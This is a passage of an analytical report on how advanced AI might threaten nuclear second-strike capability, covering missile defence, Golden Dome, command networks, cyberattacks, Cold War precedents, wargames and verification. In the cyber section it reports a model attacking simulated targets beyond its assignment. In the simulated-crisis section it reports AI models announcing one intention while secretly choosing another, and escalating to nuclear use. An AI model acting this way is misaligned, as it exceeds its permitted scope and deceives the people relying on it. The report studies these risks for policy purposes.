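Some weapons avoid missile interceptors altogether. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo, can supposedly travel thousands of miles to an enemy coast. At a hypothetical 100 km/h it would take about four days to cross 10,000 km, but a weapon meant for retaliation doesn't have to be fast. The target country would have to detect Poseidon with undersea sensors near its own coast, where it could place them freely. Even a perfect defence against Poseidon would not stop bombers or low-flying cruise missiles, including Russia's nuclear-powered Burevestnik. In 2021 China reportedly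 tested a glider that travelled part of the way in orbit, which would let it approach from an unexpected direction.

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a state facing a perfect missile defence might even place nuclear devices in its rival's territory before a war. This would be extremely dangerous in peacetime, since discovery could start the war that the devices were meant to deter. A state would probably consider it only if it had lost faith in every safer method.

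### Which limits AI could relax

AI could help with the defender's information problems. If it could confirm within a second or two that a launch was a real attack, the defender could skip the 30-second pause, and the number of interceptors needed for one Hwasong-18 would fall from 3,600 to about 1,600. Calculating the missile's path instantly would save another 15 seconds and cut the number to roughly 1,200. But the government would have to let software fire weapons in space with almost no human review.

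AI can't make an enemy rocket burn longer or keep a satellite in low orbit above one launch site. It might help engineers design faster interceptors, which would reach further. But faster interceptors need more fuel, and the 2003 study found that the system's total weight was lowest with an interceptor speed of about 4 km a second.

AI could also reduce the cost of missile defence. Each additional missile would cost the attacker about $20 million, based on the price of the American Minuteman III, and the defender would need 1,600 more interceptors to counter it. To spend no more than the attacker, the defender would have to build and launch each interceptor for at most $12,500.

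| Price of each interceptor in orbit | Basis | Cost of matching one $20 million missile |
|---|---|---|
| $19–32 million | Past military space projects | $31–52 billion |
| $1.8 million | What Starlink satellites cost per tonne | $2.9 billion |
| $100,000 | Pimpale's hundredfold price cut | $160 million |
| $12,500 | Break-even | $20 million |

Commercial methods could therefore lower the price at least tenfold without superintelligence, although satellites built so cheaply would probably not be reliable enough, according to the study. Even at Pimpale's price, the defender would spend eight times as much as its rival.

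AI could make the biggest difference in the midcourse phase. A ground-based interceptor at home doesn't depend on a satellite's position, and it has 20 minutes or more to reach the warhead. If AI could reliably distinguish warheads from balloons, the defender could stop wasting interceptors on decoys. Interceptors now cost about $70 million each. If AI also cut their price to $7 million and made one enough for each warhead, destroying a warhead would cost less than the $10 million assumed earlier for a warhead and its share of a missile. Forty such interceptors might then stop most of the warheads that survived a first strike.

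Whether AI can tell a warhead from a decoy depends on what the sensors can detect. Objects that look alike may still spin or cool slightly differently, and software could find patterns in radar and heat readings that people would miss. But it would have little real data to learn from, because the United States has held only 20 intercept tests in 25 years, some costing $200–300 million each, and its rivals keep their decoys secret. A superintelligent system could simulate and study millions of decoys, but that wouldn't reveal which ones a rival had built. A nuclear explosion in space could also blind radars and heat sensors for a time, leaving the software without their readings.

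### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a national missile shield in January 2025, soon named Golden Dome. His order called for protection against every kind of missile attack, including one by Russia or China, and for large numbers of interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles during their boost phase.

El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, wants its first stage to deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a strike meant to kill American leaders. This stage will mostly connect and improve equipment that the armed forces already own. The second stage, due in 2035, would add technology that isn't ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons and new sensors.

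Guetlein told lawmakers that the Pentagon won't produce boost-phase orbital interceptors if it can't do so affordably (Defense One, 2026). In April the Space Force announced contracts worth up to $3.2 billion for 12 companies to develop orbital interceptors. By the end of November it had cut five companies from parts of the competition for poor performance at the first milestone, according to a Bloomberg report carried by CNA (*SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*). SpaceX lost its place in the software contest but is still competing to build the hardware.

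The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, priced a system broadly matching Trump's order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The table compares this with other estimates. Todd Harrison is a defence analyst at the American Enterprise Institute.

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, May 2025 | The whole system | $175 billion |
| Guetlein, 2026 | The programme through 2035 | $185 billion |
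| CBO, May 2026 | A system that meets the order, over 20 years | $1.2 trillion |
| CBO, May 2026 | The same system without interceptors in orbit | $448 billion |
| Harrison | A range of possible designs | $250 billion to $2.4 trillion |

Winter-Levy's figure of $3.5 trillion is higher than any of these. Much of the disagreement is about what the government will build. Hussein (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the CBO describes its estimate as "one illustrative approach" and not the price of a specific plan. Guetlein objects that outside estimators take the cost of an old system and multiply it. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) quotes him as saying that his team is "laser focused on affordability".

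The CBO's design has 7,800 interceptors in orbit and could engage only ten missiles at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. That is 780 interceptors per missile, between the physicists' figures of 400 for a slow-burning missile and 1,600 for a fast-burning one. Removing the orbital layer would save about $743 billion over 20 years, or about $74 billion for each missile it could engage at once.

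Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* quotes the CBO's judgement that Golden Dome could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. Golden Dome alone would therefore leave either country able to retaliate in the 2030s. It could matter more after a first strike had destroyed most of that country's missiles.

Golden Dome may also never reach that size. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April 2026, roughly an eighth of Guetlein's estimate. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that work was continuing in November with money already committed. But in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026), a former Pentagon official says the programme may not outlast Trump's presidency, partly because of its cost and its close association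 with him.

### How a launch order gets through

Lalwani counts more than 150 systems in American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio networks. Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 of them. Several networks can carry the same order, using different frequencies and software, so one failure doesn't stop leaders from sending it.

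If a launch order can travel by five independent routes and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each, the attacker has only a 59 per cent chance of blocking all five. A flaw shared by all five would raise that chance, which is a good reason for governments to use different software and keep some old equipment.

Some command posts are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. The attacker may already know where they are, so AI that finds hidden targets wouldn't help. Other command posts are aircraft. Because of the Earth's curvature, ground radar can't detect an aircraft at 10 km altitude from much more than 400 km away. Satellites with AI might track it over longer distances, but an aircraft flying at 800 km/h could be anywhere within an area of 500,000 square km by the end of a missile's half-hour flight.

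Britain has arranged for retaliation even if its government no longer exists. Each of its missile submarines carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens the letter, which may contain an order to retaliate. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of the commander's checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. An attacker that cut every link between London and the submarine would therefore give the commander a reason to open the letter.

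The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", for the same purpose. Winter-Levy says it was designed to retaliate automatically if it determined that the national leadership had been destroyed. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes a less automatic system, in which a few officers in a deep bunker made the final decision. They would act if leaders had activated the system beforehand, contact with those leaders had ceased and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. They would then launch rockets that flew over the country broadcasting the firing order to the surviving missiles, so the order didn't depend on cables or radio stations on the ground.

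### What AI can do in cyberspace

AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks improved quickly in 2026. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk in cybersecurity in February. On 1 September it placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the top level, and explained the decision in *Path to Astra*. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, "Critical" meant roughly that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

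AISI also tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that Astra completed an attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 6.3 per cent. OpenAI's agents have also broken into a real company, Hugging Face.

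These results show that AI can do much of the work of skilled hackers on ordinary networks, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform against nuclear command networks. Company networks connect to the internet and use common commercial software, which a model can study in advance. Nuclear networks use specialised equipment that outsiders may never have seen, and parts of them are isolated or barely digital. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in one of its nuclear command systems until 2019. Newer equipment in the 2030s may give attackers more opportunities, and Shanahan warns that AI in connected systems could introduce new weaknesses.

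Blocking a nuclear launch order would also require more reliable cyberattacks than crime does. A criminal can make a good living by breaking into three companies out of ten, but a state would have to block every route the order could take, on its first attempt and at a time set by the rest of its attack. The defenders could also use AI to find and repair the flaws it planned to exploit.

Sulmeyer gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had strategic effects: experts are scarce, attackers can't predict the results with confidence, and secrecy rules make operations hard to organise. He expects AI to relieve the shortage of experts most. Of the other two, unpredictable results are probably the bigger obstacle to an attack on nuclear command, because a leader has to know that the enemy can't fire. A million AI hackers could search for flaws far faster than people can, but they couldn't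 rehearse on the real network.

### Why a cyberattack would more likely cause delay

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack both the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command and the hardest to assess. Command systems almost certainly have flaws, but nobody outside a few secret organisations knows how serious they are or whether a rival has already found them. Public evidence can establish physical facts, such as that seawater blocks radar, but not the security of a particular network.

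He thinks a successful attack might give the attacker time to finish a first strike. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly predicts that an attack on command systems would suppress decisions for minutes or hours. Blocking retaliation permanently would be much harder, because officers can repair equipment, switch to another network or send the order again.

A short delay would do the most damage to a country that relied on launch on warning, because the attacker's missiles could land before the country's leaders regained their warning data or link to the silos. In peacetime, a delay of several hours could also stop China from loading its stored warheads onto launchers before the attacker struck the storage sites.

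The same delay would add very little risk for submarines. In Stefanick's example, where American submarines take 63 days on average to find a target, 12 extra hours would give them less than a 1 per cent chance of finding any particular missile submarine. A missile submarine can stay hidden for weeks while its government restores communications. To prevent retaliation, the attacker would have to block every communication route for that whole time, and even that might not be enough against Britain.

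A cyberattack could also provoke the retaliation it was meant to prevent. A government that discovered intruders in its nuclear networks might conclude that a first strike was about to begin, and launch or disperse its forces while it still could. An attacker would need long-term access to those networks to be ready at the right moment, and its risk of discovery would grow the longer it stayed.

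## How governments act when they fear for their deterrent

Governments can't inspect a rival's secret AI projects, so they have to judge the threat to their own nuclear forces from boasts, leaks and incomplete intelligence. A government that overestimated the threat might build more warheads, keep them on higher alert or let a machine decide when to fire them.

### Goldstein and Salib's dilemma

Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear deterrence matters more to the AGI race than AGI itself does. If AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the race won't rule the world, because any rival with a surviving arsenal can refuse its most important demands. If AGI erodes deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because the country with AGI would have a reason to attack before others caught up, and the others would take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

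As far as anyone outside the government knows, only the American president can order a nuclear launch. If the government feared that AI-guided drones could assassinate the president, it might let more people give the order. Other states might build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. A weaker state might hide a stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote place and threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating it there. Missile defence could not prevent this because the state would not need to launch any missiles.

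That last threat is less believable than the others. Most forecasts of nuclear winter depend on soot from burning cities, and a stockpile detonated in a desert would produce far less of it. But the fallout could still do terrible damage, and a state considering such a threat would already be desperate.

The dilemma leaves out the possibility that AGI might leave deterrence intact while a government believes it has been undermined. Suppose a government thinks there is a 2 per cent chance each year that its rival will attempt a disarming strike. It expects an automatic retaliation system to halve that chance, and it accepts a 0.5 per cent chance each year that the system will fire by accident. By its own estimate, it has reduced the yearly risk of nuclear war from 2 to 1.5 per cent. But if the true chance of a strike was only 0.1 per cent, it has raised the risk from 0.1 to 0.55 per cent.

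### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its position was the closest historical parallel to that of a state whose rivals have lost their nuclear deterrents, and several prominent people wanted to exploit it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In 1948 Winston Churchill told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless Soviet forces left Berlin and eastern Germany.

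The United States had fewer bombs than most of these people knew. It had 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, according to figures the government later released. In May 1949 a Pentagon committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But it also concluded that the Soviet Union would fight on and could still overrun much of western Europe, so the Soviet army itself acted as a deterrent.

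American officials also thought they had more time. Until the Soviet test, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for it, almost four years too late. Many officials were repelled by the idea of launching a surprise attack, and the United States had sent most of its wartime army home.

Calls for preventive war grew louder after the American nuclear monopoly ended. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that Americans should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". A few days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. President Truman then rejected preventive war in a radio address. In a 1988 article, *A "Wasting Asset"*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg found that worry about the shrinking American lead had influenced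 officials in the early 1950s much more than scholars had realised. This fits the theory described earlier that a state is most tempted to start a preventive war when it expects to lose its advantage.

The American nuclear monopoly shows that a country can hold an unmatched weapon for four years without using it against its main rival. It is weaker evidence of what a country with superintelligence would do. Truman had to choose between peace and a long, bloody war that he might not win, while Aschenbrenner and Pimpale imagine a quick victory with far fewer deaths. If AI made such a victory possible, one of the strongest reasons for American restraint would disappear.

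Stalin resisted the American nuclear monopoly. He kept a large army in Europe, rushed to build his own bomb, and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before the Soviet Union had any nuclear weapons.

### Two Soviet scares

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against missiles. Soviet leaders feared the technology, though it never worked. In 1986 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and discussed eliminating nuclear weapons. Mint recounts that the talks broke down over whether the United States should confine tests of the shield to laboratories. The shield existed only as research, but the possibility that it would one day work was enough to prevent an agreement.

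Soviet fear of the American missile shield didn't last. In 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that any deal on medium-range missiles also limit the shield, and the two countries agreed to scrap all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Physicists could calculate what a laser in orbit would do to a missile, and Soviet scientists had by then concluded that cheap countermeasures would defeat the shield. A rival's experts might similarly calm their leaders about AI, but only if they had something definite to analyse, and nobody can yet calculate what a superintelligent system might invent.

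The other scare involved a KGB computer program, described in a 1990 study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government released in 2015. The program compared Soviet and American power using thousands of military, economic and political measurements, with American power set at 100. Its operators thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 and dangerously weak below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

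Soviet spies were meanwhile looking for signs of an attack, such as lights left on at night in Western ministries. During a NATO exercise in November 1983, Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. They didn't attack, although the score from their own program indicated that their position was getting worse. In this case, fear led to suspicion and higher alert but not to preventive war. One case doesn't show that fearful governments will always hold back, and if the score had fallen faster, Soviet leaders would have had less time to find out that they were wrong.

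### What worried states are already doing

The table sets out four ways to protect a deterrent and whether China and Russia are using them.

| Response | China | Russia | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads | From the low 200s in 2020 to about 620 in January 2026 | No large recent increase | The rival builds more too |
| Launch on warning | Building the satellites and command links | Able to do it for decades | A false alarm starts a war |
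| Automated retaliation | No public evidence | Perimeter, which officers control | A fault or misreading fires missiles |
| Weapons that avoid missile defence | A glider that travelled partly in orbit, reportedly tested in 2021 | Poseidon and Burevestnik | An arms race in new kinds of weapon |

A larger arsenal is expensive but makes a sudden war less likely, because its owner can wait and still have enough weapons left to retaliate. Launch on warning is cheaper but more dangerous, because a warning can be false. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket exhaust.

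Automated retaliation removes people like Petrov from the decision to launch. A dead-hand system might be built to fire unless officers sent it a cancelling signal every hour. If they failed by mistake once in a million attempts, the chance of an accidental launch over ten years would be about 8 per cent. Requiring the signal daily would reduce the chance to about 0.4 per cent, but the system might then wait almost a day after an attack before firing, giving the attacker time to find and destroy it. A government that feared very fast AI attacks would want the shorter interval and have to accept the larger risk of an accidental launch.

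Nearly all the documented reasons for Chinese and Russian behaviour concern ordinary American weapons. When Putin presented Poseidon and Burevestnik in 2018, he blamed America's withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences. In May 2026 China and Russia declared that America's Golden Dome missile defence threatened strategic stability, according to GDN Online. China's effort to build a force that could survive a first strike was well under way by 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released.

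China has also warned that military AI could cause miscalculation and damage the "global strategic balance and stability", in a 2021 position paper that Lonergan quotes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). This warning does not show that China is building warheads because of AI. SIPRI estimates that China's build-up slowed in 2025, a year of rapid progress in AI. The slowdown is only weak evidence against AI as a motive, since decisions about warheads take years to affect warhead counts, but there is little evidence that the AI race is already driving the build-up.

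### What people do in simulated crises

Researchers can't run experiments on real governments that fear for their nuclear deterrent, so they use games and surveys. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran one of the largest such games, with 580 players from government, the armed forces, business and universities. Each team played the leaders of a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers varied whether a team's own nuclear command system had a weakness that hackers could use, and whether the team had a way to hack its rival's.

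*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) reports that fear of being hacked didn't make wargame teams rush to use nuclear weapons, though some frightened teams did hand launch authority to lower-ranking officers or to machines. Teams that could hack their rival were more dangerous, because they were overconfident in the cyberattack and became more willing to attack the rival's nuclear forces.

These results suggest that a government with better AI might do more to start a war than its weaker rival, by trusting an advantage it couldn't test. They count against the idea that the weaker side would panic and strike first. The players faced only a cyber weakness, though, and had no reason to think their country would soon become defenceless. A team that expected its deterrent to fail completely within a year might have acted differently.

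In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz examined why a state might automate its nuclear weapons. A threat of nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a machine can no longer back down, which should make the threat more convincing. The economist Thomas Schelling described the same logic during the Cold War. In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other driver to swerve.

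Schwartz and Horowitz tested how British members of parliament and two samples of the British public respond to automated nuclear threats. Respondents read about a crisis in which Russia invaded Estonia and made a nuclear threat. Some read that an automated system would carry out the threat, and others read that people would decide whether to carry it out. Respondents found the automated threat more credible, and it could make them more willing to back down.

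This result is worrying because it gives leaders a reason to choose a more dangerous system, but it has limits. Members of parliament don't command Britain's nuclear weapons, and people filling in a survey may back down more easily than a prime minister with allies to protect. The respondents also had to accept that the machine was real and that nobody could switch it off, whereas a real government would probably suspect a bluff. When the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel with Trump in July 2025, Trump announced that he was moving two nuclear submarines closer to Russia.

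### What AI models do in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had AI models play the leaders of two countries. One country had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who tolerated risk. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

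On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted each other's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could contradict the announcement. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

*New Scientist* reported that at least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, which would be 20 out of 21. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats provoked escalation more often than they won concessions. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although models sometimes reduced the violence.

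The games with deadlines are the most relevant to fear of a rival's AI, because a deadline gives the losing side limited time to act. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won 75 per cent of its games with a deadline and none without one. It won six of its 12 games overall, so it must have played eight with a deadline and four without. If deadlines had made no difference, the chance of all six wins falling among those eight games would have been only about 3 per cent. Payne describes one model as passive in open-ended games but ready to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. Claude Sonnet 4 did better without deadlines, winning all its open-ended games and a third of the others.

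These results are more useful as a warning about AI advisers than as a forecast of what presidents would do. Nothing real was at stake for the models, and every game ended with a winner, 86 per cent of them by knockout, so the rules may have rewarded aggression more than a real crisis would. Payne also cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which AI models handled a crisis between the United States and China more aggressively than national security experts did, and their responses changed easily with how the researchers described it. A leader who already feared for the deterrent might ask an AI model for advice and be told that waiting was the riskiest choice.

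### What the three powers have agreed

The United States and China took a small step against automated retaliation in November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi agreed that people must stay in charge of any decision to fire nuclear weapons. In the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before.

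The promise covers only the decision to fire, so a government could keep it while using AI to search for all of its rival's submarines and mobile launchers. It could also let AI decide what its early-warning officers see, in which case a president might still formally make the decision but have only one version of the facts to base it on.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23 on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control. It urges nuclear-armed states to keep humans in charge. More than 100 countries supported the resolution, but it isn't binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

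Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks between their governments on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* by CISS, Tsinghua University's security studies centre. When they met in Washington in September, they added a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

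Lonergan points out that these arrangements don't limit either country's AI and include no way to verify or enforce anything. She compares them to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which helped rivals communicate and avoid accidents. An incident channel could be valuable if an AI system escaped its operators and attacked a foreign network, because the victim might otherwise blame the other government. But it wouldn't reassure a government that feared its rival was secretly learning to find its submarines.

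The Shenzhen declaration of 19 November 2026 doesn't mention AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints the full text, whose four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. In the point on nuclear weapons, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it.

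The declaration was separate from a meeting between Trump and Xi on the same day. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports that Xi used the meeting to call for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That would go much further than the 2024 statement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it doesn't appear in anything they published. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. A tired officer who approves 100 targets an hour would technically meet the requirement Bessent described.

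The most practical next steps would reduce the danger of false alarms and have little to do with AI. ECFR suggests that the United States, Russia and China warn each other before missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, but the United States and China have none with each other. China could also open a round-the-clock crisis centre like those in the United States and Russia. Reducing the danger of false alarms matters more as China moves towards launch on warning.

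ECFR also discusses a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each country, the same as under New START. China might accept that limit today because it is unlikely to reach it soon. But a government that expected AI to find more of its launchers would want the freedom to build extra ones, so it could find even a generous limit hard to accept.

### Whether promises could be verified

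A promise not to use AI against a rival's deterrent would be worth little unless the rival could check it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building the check into AI chips. Each chip would carry a second processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case, that could prove facts about what the chip had done or block certain uses.

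Neither side would trust a lock that the other had made. They suggest that each bloc could therefore design its own processor, and that every device would contain both and shut down if the two disagreed. A hidden flaw in one would then achieve nothing unless the other had the same flaw. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested a fraction *p* and someone had tampered with *n* devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

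1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1,000 devices were compromised, testing one device in every thousand would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of them. With 5,000 compromised devices, the chance would be more than 99 per cent. Such testing is useful against a state that wants to train a powerful model in secret, which takes a huge number of chips, but of little use against one that only wants to copy a finished model out of the system. Aarne and Petrie think copying a model might take a single compromised device, which inspectors would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of testing. They would rely on chip registers, guarded factories and ordinary spying to catch what testing misses.

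Even with perfect chips, it would be hard to prove what a computation was for. A program that finds trucks in satellite pictures can also look for tanks, refugees or nuclear missiles. An inspector would have to see the pictures to know which, and intelligence agencies would never allow that. It would be easier to use chips to prove that a country hadn't trained a model above an agreed size, but that limit would slow everyone's AI, not just its use against nuclear forces.

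Governments could more easily verify limits on the equipment a disarming strike would need. They can count interceptors in orbit with radar and telescopes. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly capped each side's ground-based interceptors at 200, and later at 100, and each side checked compliance mostly by satellite. Limits would again be hardest to verify for AI that draws better conclusions from images and intercepted messages a country already has, because it needs no new equipment that anyone could count.

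During the Cold War, some analysts proposed zones in which neither navy would hunt the other's missile submarines. The idea failed because the US Navy planned to hunt Soviet missile submarines in a war. If Stefanick is right that American submarines would take months to find their targets, the United States would give up less by agreeing to such zones today. China and Russia could enforce the zones without inspectors or special chips because they already watch those waters for intruders, though a quiet enough submarine or drone might still get through.
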